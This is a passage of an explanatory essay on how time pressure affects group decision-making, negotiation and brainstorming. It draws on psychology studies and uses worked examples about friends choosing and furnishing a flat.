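When a group strongly prefers the wrong option, time pressure probably makes it harder for the group to change its mind. Two experiments found that time pressure harmed such groups' decisions, while a third applied only weak time pressure and produced an unreliable result. When the group's preference is mild, the two available results conflict.

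These results also reveal a weakness in the Attentional Focus Model, which can fit almost any result unless researchers can tell in advance what a group will notice. Kelly and Karau had expected the shared facts to stand out most to groups with a strong preference, so that time pressure would do harm. When those groups seemed to do slightly better, they suggested that the unshared facts might have stood out. Bowman notes that the model can also explain his opposite result, by assuming that the shared facts stood out. *Time Pressure and Team Performance* (Karau and Kelly, 2004), a later review, discusses how the effects might depend on the type of task, the structure of the group and its members' personalities. It also discusses how to study attention.

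### Getting unshared facts into the discussion

A hurried group might lose information because its members take in fewer facts when they read about the problem, or because they know the facts but don't bring them up. One experiment distinguished these possibilities by putting people under time pressure before they read the facts. Before the discussion, the hurried members remembered as much as the unhurried ones, but their groups restricted what they talked about. They seem to have left out whatever they judged less important.

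If people know the facts but don't mention them, a group can improve without more reading time. Bowman's underlining, one way to prompt people to mention them, raised the success rate of hurried groups with fact sheets from 23% to 43%, about the same as for unhurried groups with ordinary sheets. The size of the benefit is uncertain because only 14 hurried groups used underlined sheets, but Karau also found that labelling the unshared facts led groups to mention more of them and choose better.

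Outside an experiment, nobody can underline the facts that only one person knows, because nobody has a list of what everyone knows. *Is a Meeting Worth the Time?* recommends collecting information privately from each person during a meeting. The three friends could each spend two minutes writing down what they had noticed about both flats and then read out their lists. The renter would write down the damp even if it seemed unrelated to the others' discussion. The paper acknowledges that the executive running a meeting may not want all the information to come out.

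The friends might also do better to wait before saying which flat they prefer. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment in which participants received all of a group's information. Those who first heard which candidate the other members preferred were less likely to identify the best one, and a memory test suggested that they had paid less attention to the facts. A group in a hurry may be tempted to start with a show of hands, which could settle the matter at once.

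People with different backgrounds may have more unshared knowledge to offer, but a hurried team may use less of it. *Gender diversity and team performance under time pressure* (2022) draws on an argument by Kruglanski and colleagues that time pressure makes groups rely more on stereotypes, reject dissenting views and press members to conform. The paper argues that time pressure could therefore be particularly harmful to diverse teams.

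### Negotiating in a hurry

The three friends want the same thing, a good flat, so each has a reason to share what she knows. A renter and a landlord have partly opposed interests, and each may prefer to keep some information private. But both can lose if neither learns what the other cares about.

Suppose a renter and a landlord have to agree on the rent and the length of the lease. The renter wants a low rent, worth 60 points to her, and a short lease, worth 20. The landlord wants a long lease, worth 60 points to him, and a high rent, worth 20. If they meet halfway on both, each gets half of 80 points, or 40. If they agree on a low rent and a long lease, each gets 60.

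The renter will miss this deal if she assumes that whatever is good for the landlord must be bad for her. *The influence of need for closure on expectations* calls this the "fixed pie" assumption and describes it as a frequent error in negotiations. To correct it, she has to learn that the landlord cares more about the lease than about the rent, which takes some questions and thought.

The psychologist Carsten De Dreu tested how time pressure affects negotiation in two studies, reported in *Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation* (2003). In one, hurried negotiators relied more on stereotypes about their counterparts. In the other, they were less likely to give up the mistaken assumption that one side's gain must be the other's loss, and so reached agreements that served both sides less well. A stronger wish for a definite answer, known as need for closure, accounted for both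 effects.

Time pressure has advantages in negotiation too. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998), a meta-analysis, found that time pressure made negotiators concede more, cooperate more and reach agreement more often. The effect on how they negotiated was stronger in simple negotiations and when the deadline was close.

These findings are compatible, because people can reach more agreements while getting less out of each. With an hour left, the renter and landlord may be more likely to settle on 40 points each and less likely to discover the deal worth 60 each. The deadline helps them both if they would otherwise have argued for weeks and signed nothing, but it leaves each of them 20 points worse off if they would have found the better deal with another day.

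### Better decisions or more of them

A group that always takes as long as it needs will make few decisions. Moore and Tenney (2012), in *Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity*, therefore distinguish performance, which is the quality of the result, from productivity, which also accounts for the time spent. Their review finds that time pressure generally lowers performance because people explore less and rely more on familiar methods and simple rules. But each additional hour usually improves the result less than the one before, so giving a group more time can lower its productivity.

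Bowman's results show how far the two measures can diverge. At their average speeds, the hurried groups could make about 16 decisions in an hour and get four or five right, while the unhurried groups could make five and get two or three right. The hurried groups would therefore make nearly twice as many correct decisions an hour, but they would also make about 12 wrong ones, compared with three for the unhurried groups.

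Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong decision does. A team sorting hundreds of minor requests might reasonably prefer speed if somebody can correct the mistakes. The three friends, however, will make one decision and live with it for a year. A group can also score well on correct answers per hour without thinking at all. A group that tossed a coin between Bowman's two drugs would have finished in seconds and been right half the time, more often than either the hurried or the unhurried groups.

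Longer meetings do not always produce better decisions. Bowman cites research by Bluedorn, Turban and Love in which groups that sat during meetings talked longer than groups that stood, but did not make better decisions. He also mentions a study in which product development teams under time pressure did not make worse products.

Extra time may also help unevenly when members hold different facts. In the example of the two flats, if the friends mention 20% of what they know, each has only an 18% chance of hearing enough to prefer the better flat. Going from 20% to 40% adds 34 percentage points to that chance, while going from 60% to 80% adds only 15. If they can spare just a few minutes, they may be better off talking for a little longer or skipping the discussion and writing down what they know.

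## Time limits, brainstorming and creativity

The three friends have chosen a flat with a small, windowless room. They could make it a store cupboard or a study, but they would like a better idea. A fire commander needs an action that works, and the most typical one will often do, but the friends want an idea that works and is also new. This is roughly what psychologists mean by a creative idea.

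### Four ways to score a list of ideas

Researchers can count people's ideas, or divide the count by the minutes spent to get a rate. They can measure variety by sorting the ideas into categories. To measure originality, they can ask raters to score each idea, check how many other people thought of it, or have a computer calculate how far its words are in meaning from the problem.

A time limit can move these measures in different directions. Suppose the renter lists 12 uses for the room in four minutes but would have listed 20 in ten. The shorter limit lowers the number of ideas but raises the rate from two a minute to three. If her last eight ideas would all have been kinds of storage she had already covered, the shorter limit would not affect variety. The claim that people are more productive under a deadline can therefore be true of the rate but false of the other measures.

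In the standard laboratory task, people list unusual uses for a common object, such as a brick. Someone who suggests a wall, a fireplace and a garden path has had three ideas, but all are kinds of construction.

### Later ideas tend to be more original

In *Why do ideas get more creative across time?*, Beaty and Silvia (2012) gave 133 students ten minutes to think of creative uses for a brick. A computer recorded when each idea arrived. Three raters then scored the ideas from 1 to 5 without knowing who had suggested them or when.

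The students had 13.6 ideas each on average, with a burst in the first two minutes and a sharp drop afterwards. Later ideas were more creative on average, though the improvement slowed towards the end. Psychologists have known about this pattern, called the serial-order effect, since the 1950s. Each rater still gave at least three quarters of all the ideas a 1 or a 2, so most ideas were ordinary.

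The traditional explanation is that people thinking of a brick first recall closely related things, such as walls, and only gradually reach remote ones. Beaty and Silvia propose that people also have to abandon a poor strategy. They cite research by Gilhooly and colleagues in which people thought aloud during the same kind of task. About 97% began by recalling uses they already knew. Many later switched to a more fruitful method, such as imagining the object in pieces and finding uses for the parts.

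If this is right, people who are good at controlling their attention should need less time to reach original ideas. The students also took six tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Creativity rose less than half as fast over the session for someone whose average score was one standard deviation above the mean as for someone one standard deviation below it. The highest scorers' first ideas were about as good as their last. They took no longer than other students to type their first answer, which suggests they were not silently waiting for the obvious ideas to pass. Intelligence made no difference to the number of ideas.

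Beaty and Silvia call this evidence indirect because they did not observe anyone's strategy, but it still matters for deadlines. If original ideas simply take time to surface, a short limit will prevent everyone from reaching them. But if the problem is that people use the wrong strategy, some can do well in two minutes, and others might with better instructions.

The serial-order effect is consistent with the finding that skilled handball players' first ideas are often their best, because handball moves become typical by working well, whereas creativity tests give common uses for a brick low scores.

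### What a shorter session loses

Suppose the renter spends ten minutes alone thinking about the room. The numbers below are invented, but they follow the pattern in the brick study, where ideas became fewer but better as time passed.

| Minutes | Ideas | Chance that each is original | Original ideas, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 6 | 10% | 0.60 |
| 2 to 4 | 3 | 15% | 0.45 |
| 4 to 6 | 2 | 20% | 0.40 |
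| 6 to 8 | 2 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 8 to 10 | 1 | 25% | 0.25 |
| Whole session | 14 | | 2.20 |

If a phone call ends a woman's brainstorming session after four minutes, she has 64% of the ideas she would have had in the full session, but only 48% of the original ones. Her chance of having at least one original idea falls from 91% to 67%.

Most of this loss comes from having fewer ideas. If all 14 ideas had the same 16% chance of being original, losing five would leave her with about 0.8 fewer original ideas. The serial-order effect accounts for the remaining 0.35 or so.

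She also has more original ideas in the early minutes, even though early ideas are worse on average. She has 0.3 original ideas a minute in the first two minutes and about 0.13 in the last two, because by then she seldom thinks of anything. If her time is valuable, she may be right to stop early. *Time Course of Creativity in Dance* describes a similar pattern among dancers creating a piece, who had more good ideas early in a session. About two thirds of these reached the day's final performance. Later ideas came much more slowly, but the dancers kept a higher percentage of them.

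The calculation assumes the phone call takes her by surprise. If she had known she had only four minutes, she might have worked faster or skipped the cupboard. Studies of the serial-order effect usually give everyone the same amount of time and examine when ideas arrive, so they can't show how people would use a shorter limit they knew about in advance.

### How large is the effect?

Researchers often describe the serial-order effect as one of the most robust in the study of creativity, meaning that studies repeatedly find it. In *“Robust” but Tiny*, Barbot, Van den Noortgate and Said-Metwaly (2026) examined its size by reanalysing 4,752 ideas from 202 people in Germany, who had two and a half minutes each to think of uses for a garbage bag, a paperclip and a rope.

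Later ideas were more original on all three measures, but an idea's place in the list explained only 2.4% of the variation in raters' scores, 3.5% in rarity, and 0.1% in distance in meaning from the object. Raters would score a person's tenth idea about 14% higher than the first. Because ideas vary so much, the tenth would outscore the first only about 64% of the time, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

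These sessions were short, and a longer one gives people more time to run out of obvious answers. Barbot and colleagues calculate that time explained about 5% of the variation in the ten-minute brick study, which is still small. Their figures for most other studies are lower, although a 2025 study that showed people examples reached about 14%.

The effect was also inconsistent within individuals. People whose paperclip ideas improved a lot did not reliably improve with the rope, so a manager could not use one such test to pick out the employees who need longer sessions.

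Barbot and colleagues also describe research by Gonthier and Besançon, in which people who listed fewer ideas had more original ones at every point in the list. Someone with five minutes can jot down a dozen quick ideas or work out three careful ones. Asking for as many as possible encourages the quick ideas, so some of the apparent effect of a short time limit may come from the instructions.

### Why people stop too soon

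People can end a session early even without a deadline because they think they have run out of good ideas. Lucas and Nordgren (2020) ran eight studies in *The creative cliff illusion* comparing how people expect their creativity to change during a session with how it actually changes.

Kellogg Insight's *Keep Brainstorming* (2021), an article from Nordgren's business school, describes several of these studies. In one, 165 people who had worked for charities spent five minutes thinking of ways to increase donations. Beforehand, they predicted how creative they would be in each minute. They expected their creativity to decline, but separate raters judged that it increased. In another study, 191 people assessed their own creativity after finishing the task, and they still thought their later ideas were less creative.

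Lucas and Nordgren think people make this mistake because they confuse how easily an idea comes with how good it is. The renter notices she is struggling and concludes that her ideas are getting worse. In a third group, of 163 people, those who often did creative work made a smaller mistake, predicting that their creativity would stay about level.

The belief that the best ideas come first may lead people to give up early. Students and alumni of the Second City comedy school had 15 minutes to write captions for a cartoon, with a first prize of $150, and could stop whenever they liked. Those who held this belief submitted fewer captions, and the judges rated fewer of their captions as highly creative. This does not prove that the belief made anyone less creative, since they may have had fewer highly creative captions only because they submitted fewer. People who find captions hard to write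 may also be more inclined to believe that ideas dry up.

An earlier paper, *People Underestimate the Value of Persistence for Creative Performance* (Lucas and Nordgren, 2015), found that people also underestimate how many more ideas they will have if they keep going. Again, the feeling of difficulty accounted for the mistake.

Both mistakes affect the decision of when to stop. A person who undervalues another minute of thinking will stop too early, even if she knows exactly what her time is worth. But the renter is right that her ideas are coming more slowly. "Keep going" is good advice for someone who needs one excellent idea and has a free evening, but not for someone with ten other problems to solve before lunch.

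### Waiting for a turn to speak

The friends might expect to do better by thinking aloud together. The advertising executive Alex Osborn popularised this method in the 1950s as brainstorming. His rules were to aim for many ideas, welcome wild ones, build on other people's and hold back criticism. He claimed that the average person could think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

To test this, researchers ask some people to brainstorm as a group and the same number to work alone for the same time. They pool the ideas of those working alone, count duplicates only once, and compare the result with the group's ideas. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, list 22 such experiments. People working alone had more ideas in 18, and the other four, all with groups of two, found no difference. A meta-analysis by Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991), also titled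 *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, confirmed that groups produce fewer and worse ideas than people working alone, and found that larger groups lose more.

Diehl and Stroebe tested three explanations. Members of a group may leave the work to others, they may fear what the others will think, or they may lose ideas because only one person can speak at a time, which psychologists call production blocking.

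Laziness explained only a small part of why groups that talked together produced fewer ideas than people working separately. In the first experiment, 48 schoolboys spent 15 minutes on how to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. Some expected the researchers to assess each boy separately, which gave them less reason to rely on the others. This raised the output of four boys in a talking group from 24 ideas to 32. But four boys working separately produced 65 ideas in total, even when they expected only a joint assessment.

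Fear of judgment reduced the number of ideas when people worked alone. If it were also the main problem in groups, increasing it should have hurt people working alone more than groups, whose members would already be afraid. The difference in the third experiment was in that direction but could easily have been due to chance, and the test was weak because there were only 16 groups, real or pooled.

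The fourth experiment isolated the effect of having to wait while others spoke. Sixty students had 15 minutes to suggest ways of reducing unemployment in Germany. Some sat in separate rooms with a panel of lights that showed when one of three other participants was speaking. Depending on the condition, they either had to stay silent while another person's light was on or could ignore the lights.

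| Arrangement | Had to take turns | Heard the others | Different ideas from four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in one room | Yes | Yes | 56 |
| Separate rooms, lights and earphones | Yes | Yes | 38 |
| Separate rooms, lights only | Yes | No | 46 |
| Separate rooms, lights they could ignore | No | No | 103 |
| Alone, no lights | No | No | 106 |

Taking turns roughly halved the number of ideas. Each row averages only three sets of four students, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Preventing students from hearing each other did not significantly help, so the distraction of listening cannot be the main problem.

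Diehl and Stroebe do not think a shortage of time explains all this, even though 15 minutes shared between four speakers leaves less than four minutes each. In the groups that met in one room, talk filled only 73% of the session, which left about four minutes of silence. Students who had to take turns were no less satisfied with the time available than the others. In the first experiment, groups had voiced more than 90% of their ideas after 10 to 12 minutes.

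The trouble seems to be that people cannot speak when an idea occurs to them. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in mind while they wait, which keeps them from developing new ones. They also suggest that people in a group relax because somebody else will fill the silence. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx (2003), in *Production blocking and idea generation*, found more direct evidence that waiting interferes with thinking by imposing delays on people working alone at computers. Long delays disrupted how people organised their search for ideas, and unpredictable delays made their thinking less flexible. Waiting can therefore reduce the variety of ideas as well as their number.

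If so, changing how the friends meet would help them more than meeting for longer. According to Rietzschel and Nijstad (2020), in *Group Creativity*, the loss disappears when people write or type their ideas at the same time, and reading one another's ideas can prompt new ones. With ten minutes, the friends could each write for six and then compare lists.

If a brainstorming group runs late, it should cut time from comparing ideas rather than from writing them down. Barbot and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ahn and colleagues in which people listed ideas alone and then shared them with a group. The quality of the shared ideas peaked early and then fell, apparently because people wanted to make a good impression and shared their best ideas first. Ending the sharing early would therefore mostly lose weaker ideas.

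The friends also need time to choose well. Rietzschel and Nijstad report that groups are poor at picking their best ideas after brainstorming, and in several studies the ideas they picked were no better than their average one. Groups tend to prefer ideas that are easy to carry out over original ones, so an extra half hour of brainstorming will not help the friends if they then choose the cupboard.

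### A pace that outlasts the deadline

Diehl and Stroebe gave every group 15 minutes, but Janice Kelly and Joseph McGrath varied the limit in an experiment published in 1985. Groups of four had a short limit for one task and a longer one for the next, or the reverse. Groups with the short limit worked faster but produced less creative work. Those that started with the short limit kept up their faster pace when they later had more time.

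Researchers call this carry-over "entrainment", and Kelly and Karau studied it further in *Entrainment of Creativity in Small Groups* (1993). A short deadline can therefore harm later work. If the friends have five minutes to plan the room on Monday and an hour on Tuesday, they may still rush through ordinary ideas on Tuesday instead of developing one.

*Time Matters in Team Performance* (2003), by Harrison and colleagues, suggests a limit to this. They followed teams through weekly sessions in which the tasks changed. Teams did not carry the pace they learned on one task over to a different one, but they resumed it when they returned to the first task. The habit seems tied to the task, so a team that rushes through a budget on Monday won't necessarily rush a design session on Tuesday.

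The teams in this study also became faster as their members got to know each other, an effect unrelated to deadlines. Teams of strangers who kept meeting eventually worked as quickly as teams whose members had known each other from the start. Teams that met only once were slower and tended to produce worse work than those that kept meeting. Speed that comes from knowing one's colleagues therefore need not reduce quality.

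Hurried groups may be less creative because they concentrate on finishing and ignore whatever seems marginal, as Karau and Kelly's Attentional Focus Model implies. Time pressure may also raise their need for closure, the wish to settle a matter. In *Effects of need for closure on creativity in small group interactions*, creative contributions made up a smaller percentage of the discussion in groups under time pressure. In a second experiment, the same was true of groups of people who generally have a high need for closure, which suggests that this need can make a group less creative even without a deadline. However, a percentage doesn't show how many creative contributions a group makes. A group that talks faster could make just as many, along with more ordinary remarks.

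Outside the laboratory, deadlines also change while people are working. Koseoglu, Shalley and Herndon, in *Task context changes*, studied this in two experiments on teams doing creative work. The time available changed without warning in one experiment, and the workload did in the other. The change came early, halfway through or late.

The researchers point out that teams usually settle on a pace within minutes, speed up slightly as the deadline approaches, and tend to rethink their approach around the halfway point. They tested both moved deadlines and added work because a team can no longer tell where halfway is when its deadline moves, while extra work doesn't change the midpoint.

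In both experiments, teams whose pace departed further from the normal pattern worked together less effectively on the creative task and produced less creative results. The effect depended on when the change came. Koseoglu and colleagues conclude that speeding up or slowing down in response to a change can do harm, even though it looks like sensible adaptation. However, the researchers controlled only the change, not the teams' pace, so a team that was already short of good ideas may have stalled or rushed for that reason.

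Together with the 1985 experiment, this suggests that a team given more time may waste it by keeping its hurried pace, or disrupt its own work by changing pace abruptly. Managers can avoid both problems by setting a realistic deadline at the start.

### Time pressure at work

Teresa Amabile and colleagues collected more than 9,000 daily diary entries from 177 people in 22 project teams at seven American companies. In *Creativity Under the Gun* (2002), Amabile, Hadley and Kramer report that they were about 45% less likely to think creatively on the days when they felt the most time pressure. The effect seemed to last into the next day or two.

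Some people still thought creatively under great pressure, typically when they could concentrate on one task without interruption and believed the work was important and the urgency real. On more typical high-pressure days, people dealt with scattered demands and unplanned meetings. Low pressure did not guarantee creativity either, since people with plenty of time sometimes worked with little engagement.

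The exceptions suggest that interruptions cause some of the harm that people attribute to deadlines. Diaries cannot settle this, because time pressure was not randomly assigned. A troubled project may lead to both long days and few good ideas. People may also write shorter entries on their busiest days and leave out ideas they had.

In a 2006 study of 170 employees, Baer and Oldham found that creativity rose and then fell as people felt more pressed for time to be creative, but only among those who were both open to new experiences and supported in their creative work by the people around them. The result therefore does not support tightening deadlines for all employees. The study was also a survey of how pressed people felt, and it did not test the effect of changing deadlines.

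### Do constraints help?

Artists and designers often say they work better within limits. Acar, Tarakci and van Knippenberg (2019) reviewed 145 studies of constraints on creativity and innovation and concluded that moderate constraints can help. But the constraints they reviewed included rules, budgets, materials and product requirements as well as time.

Time limits affect a search for ideas differently from restrictions on the ideas themselves. Suppose some friends are thinking of uses for a room and decide that they may spend only €50 on it and must not use it for storage. The storage rule eliminates the cupboard, the shelves and the wardrobe at once, so they have to start with something less obvious. A five-minute limit doesn't rule out any particular use, but if they begin with the obvious ones, as most people do, they run out of time before reaching the later, more original ones.

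Instructions can work the same way as the friends' rule. Barbot and colleagues cite research by Kaya and Acar in which telling people to be original led them to better ideas earlier in the session, although later ideas still tended to be more original. The instruction didn't reduce their time, but it gave them a reason to pass over their first ideas. Someone with only a few minutes could likewise rule out the obvious answers before starting.

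A time limit might still help by itself in two ways. It can make people start a task they would otherwise put off, and it can protect an hour from other demands, as on the good high-pressure days in the diary study. In the second case, the lack of interruptions may matter more than the time limit.

A deadline may also be more useful once people have an idea. Rietzschel and Nijstad note that outside pressure makes groups less creative but may help them put ideas into practice. The friends could leave a notepad in the empty room for a fortnight, choose an idea from it, and only then set a deadline for finishing the room.
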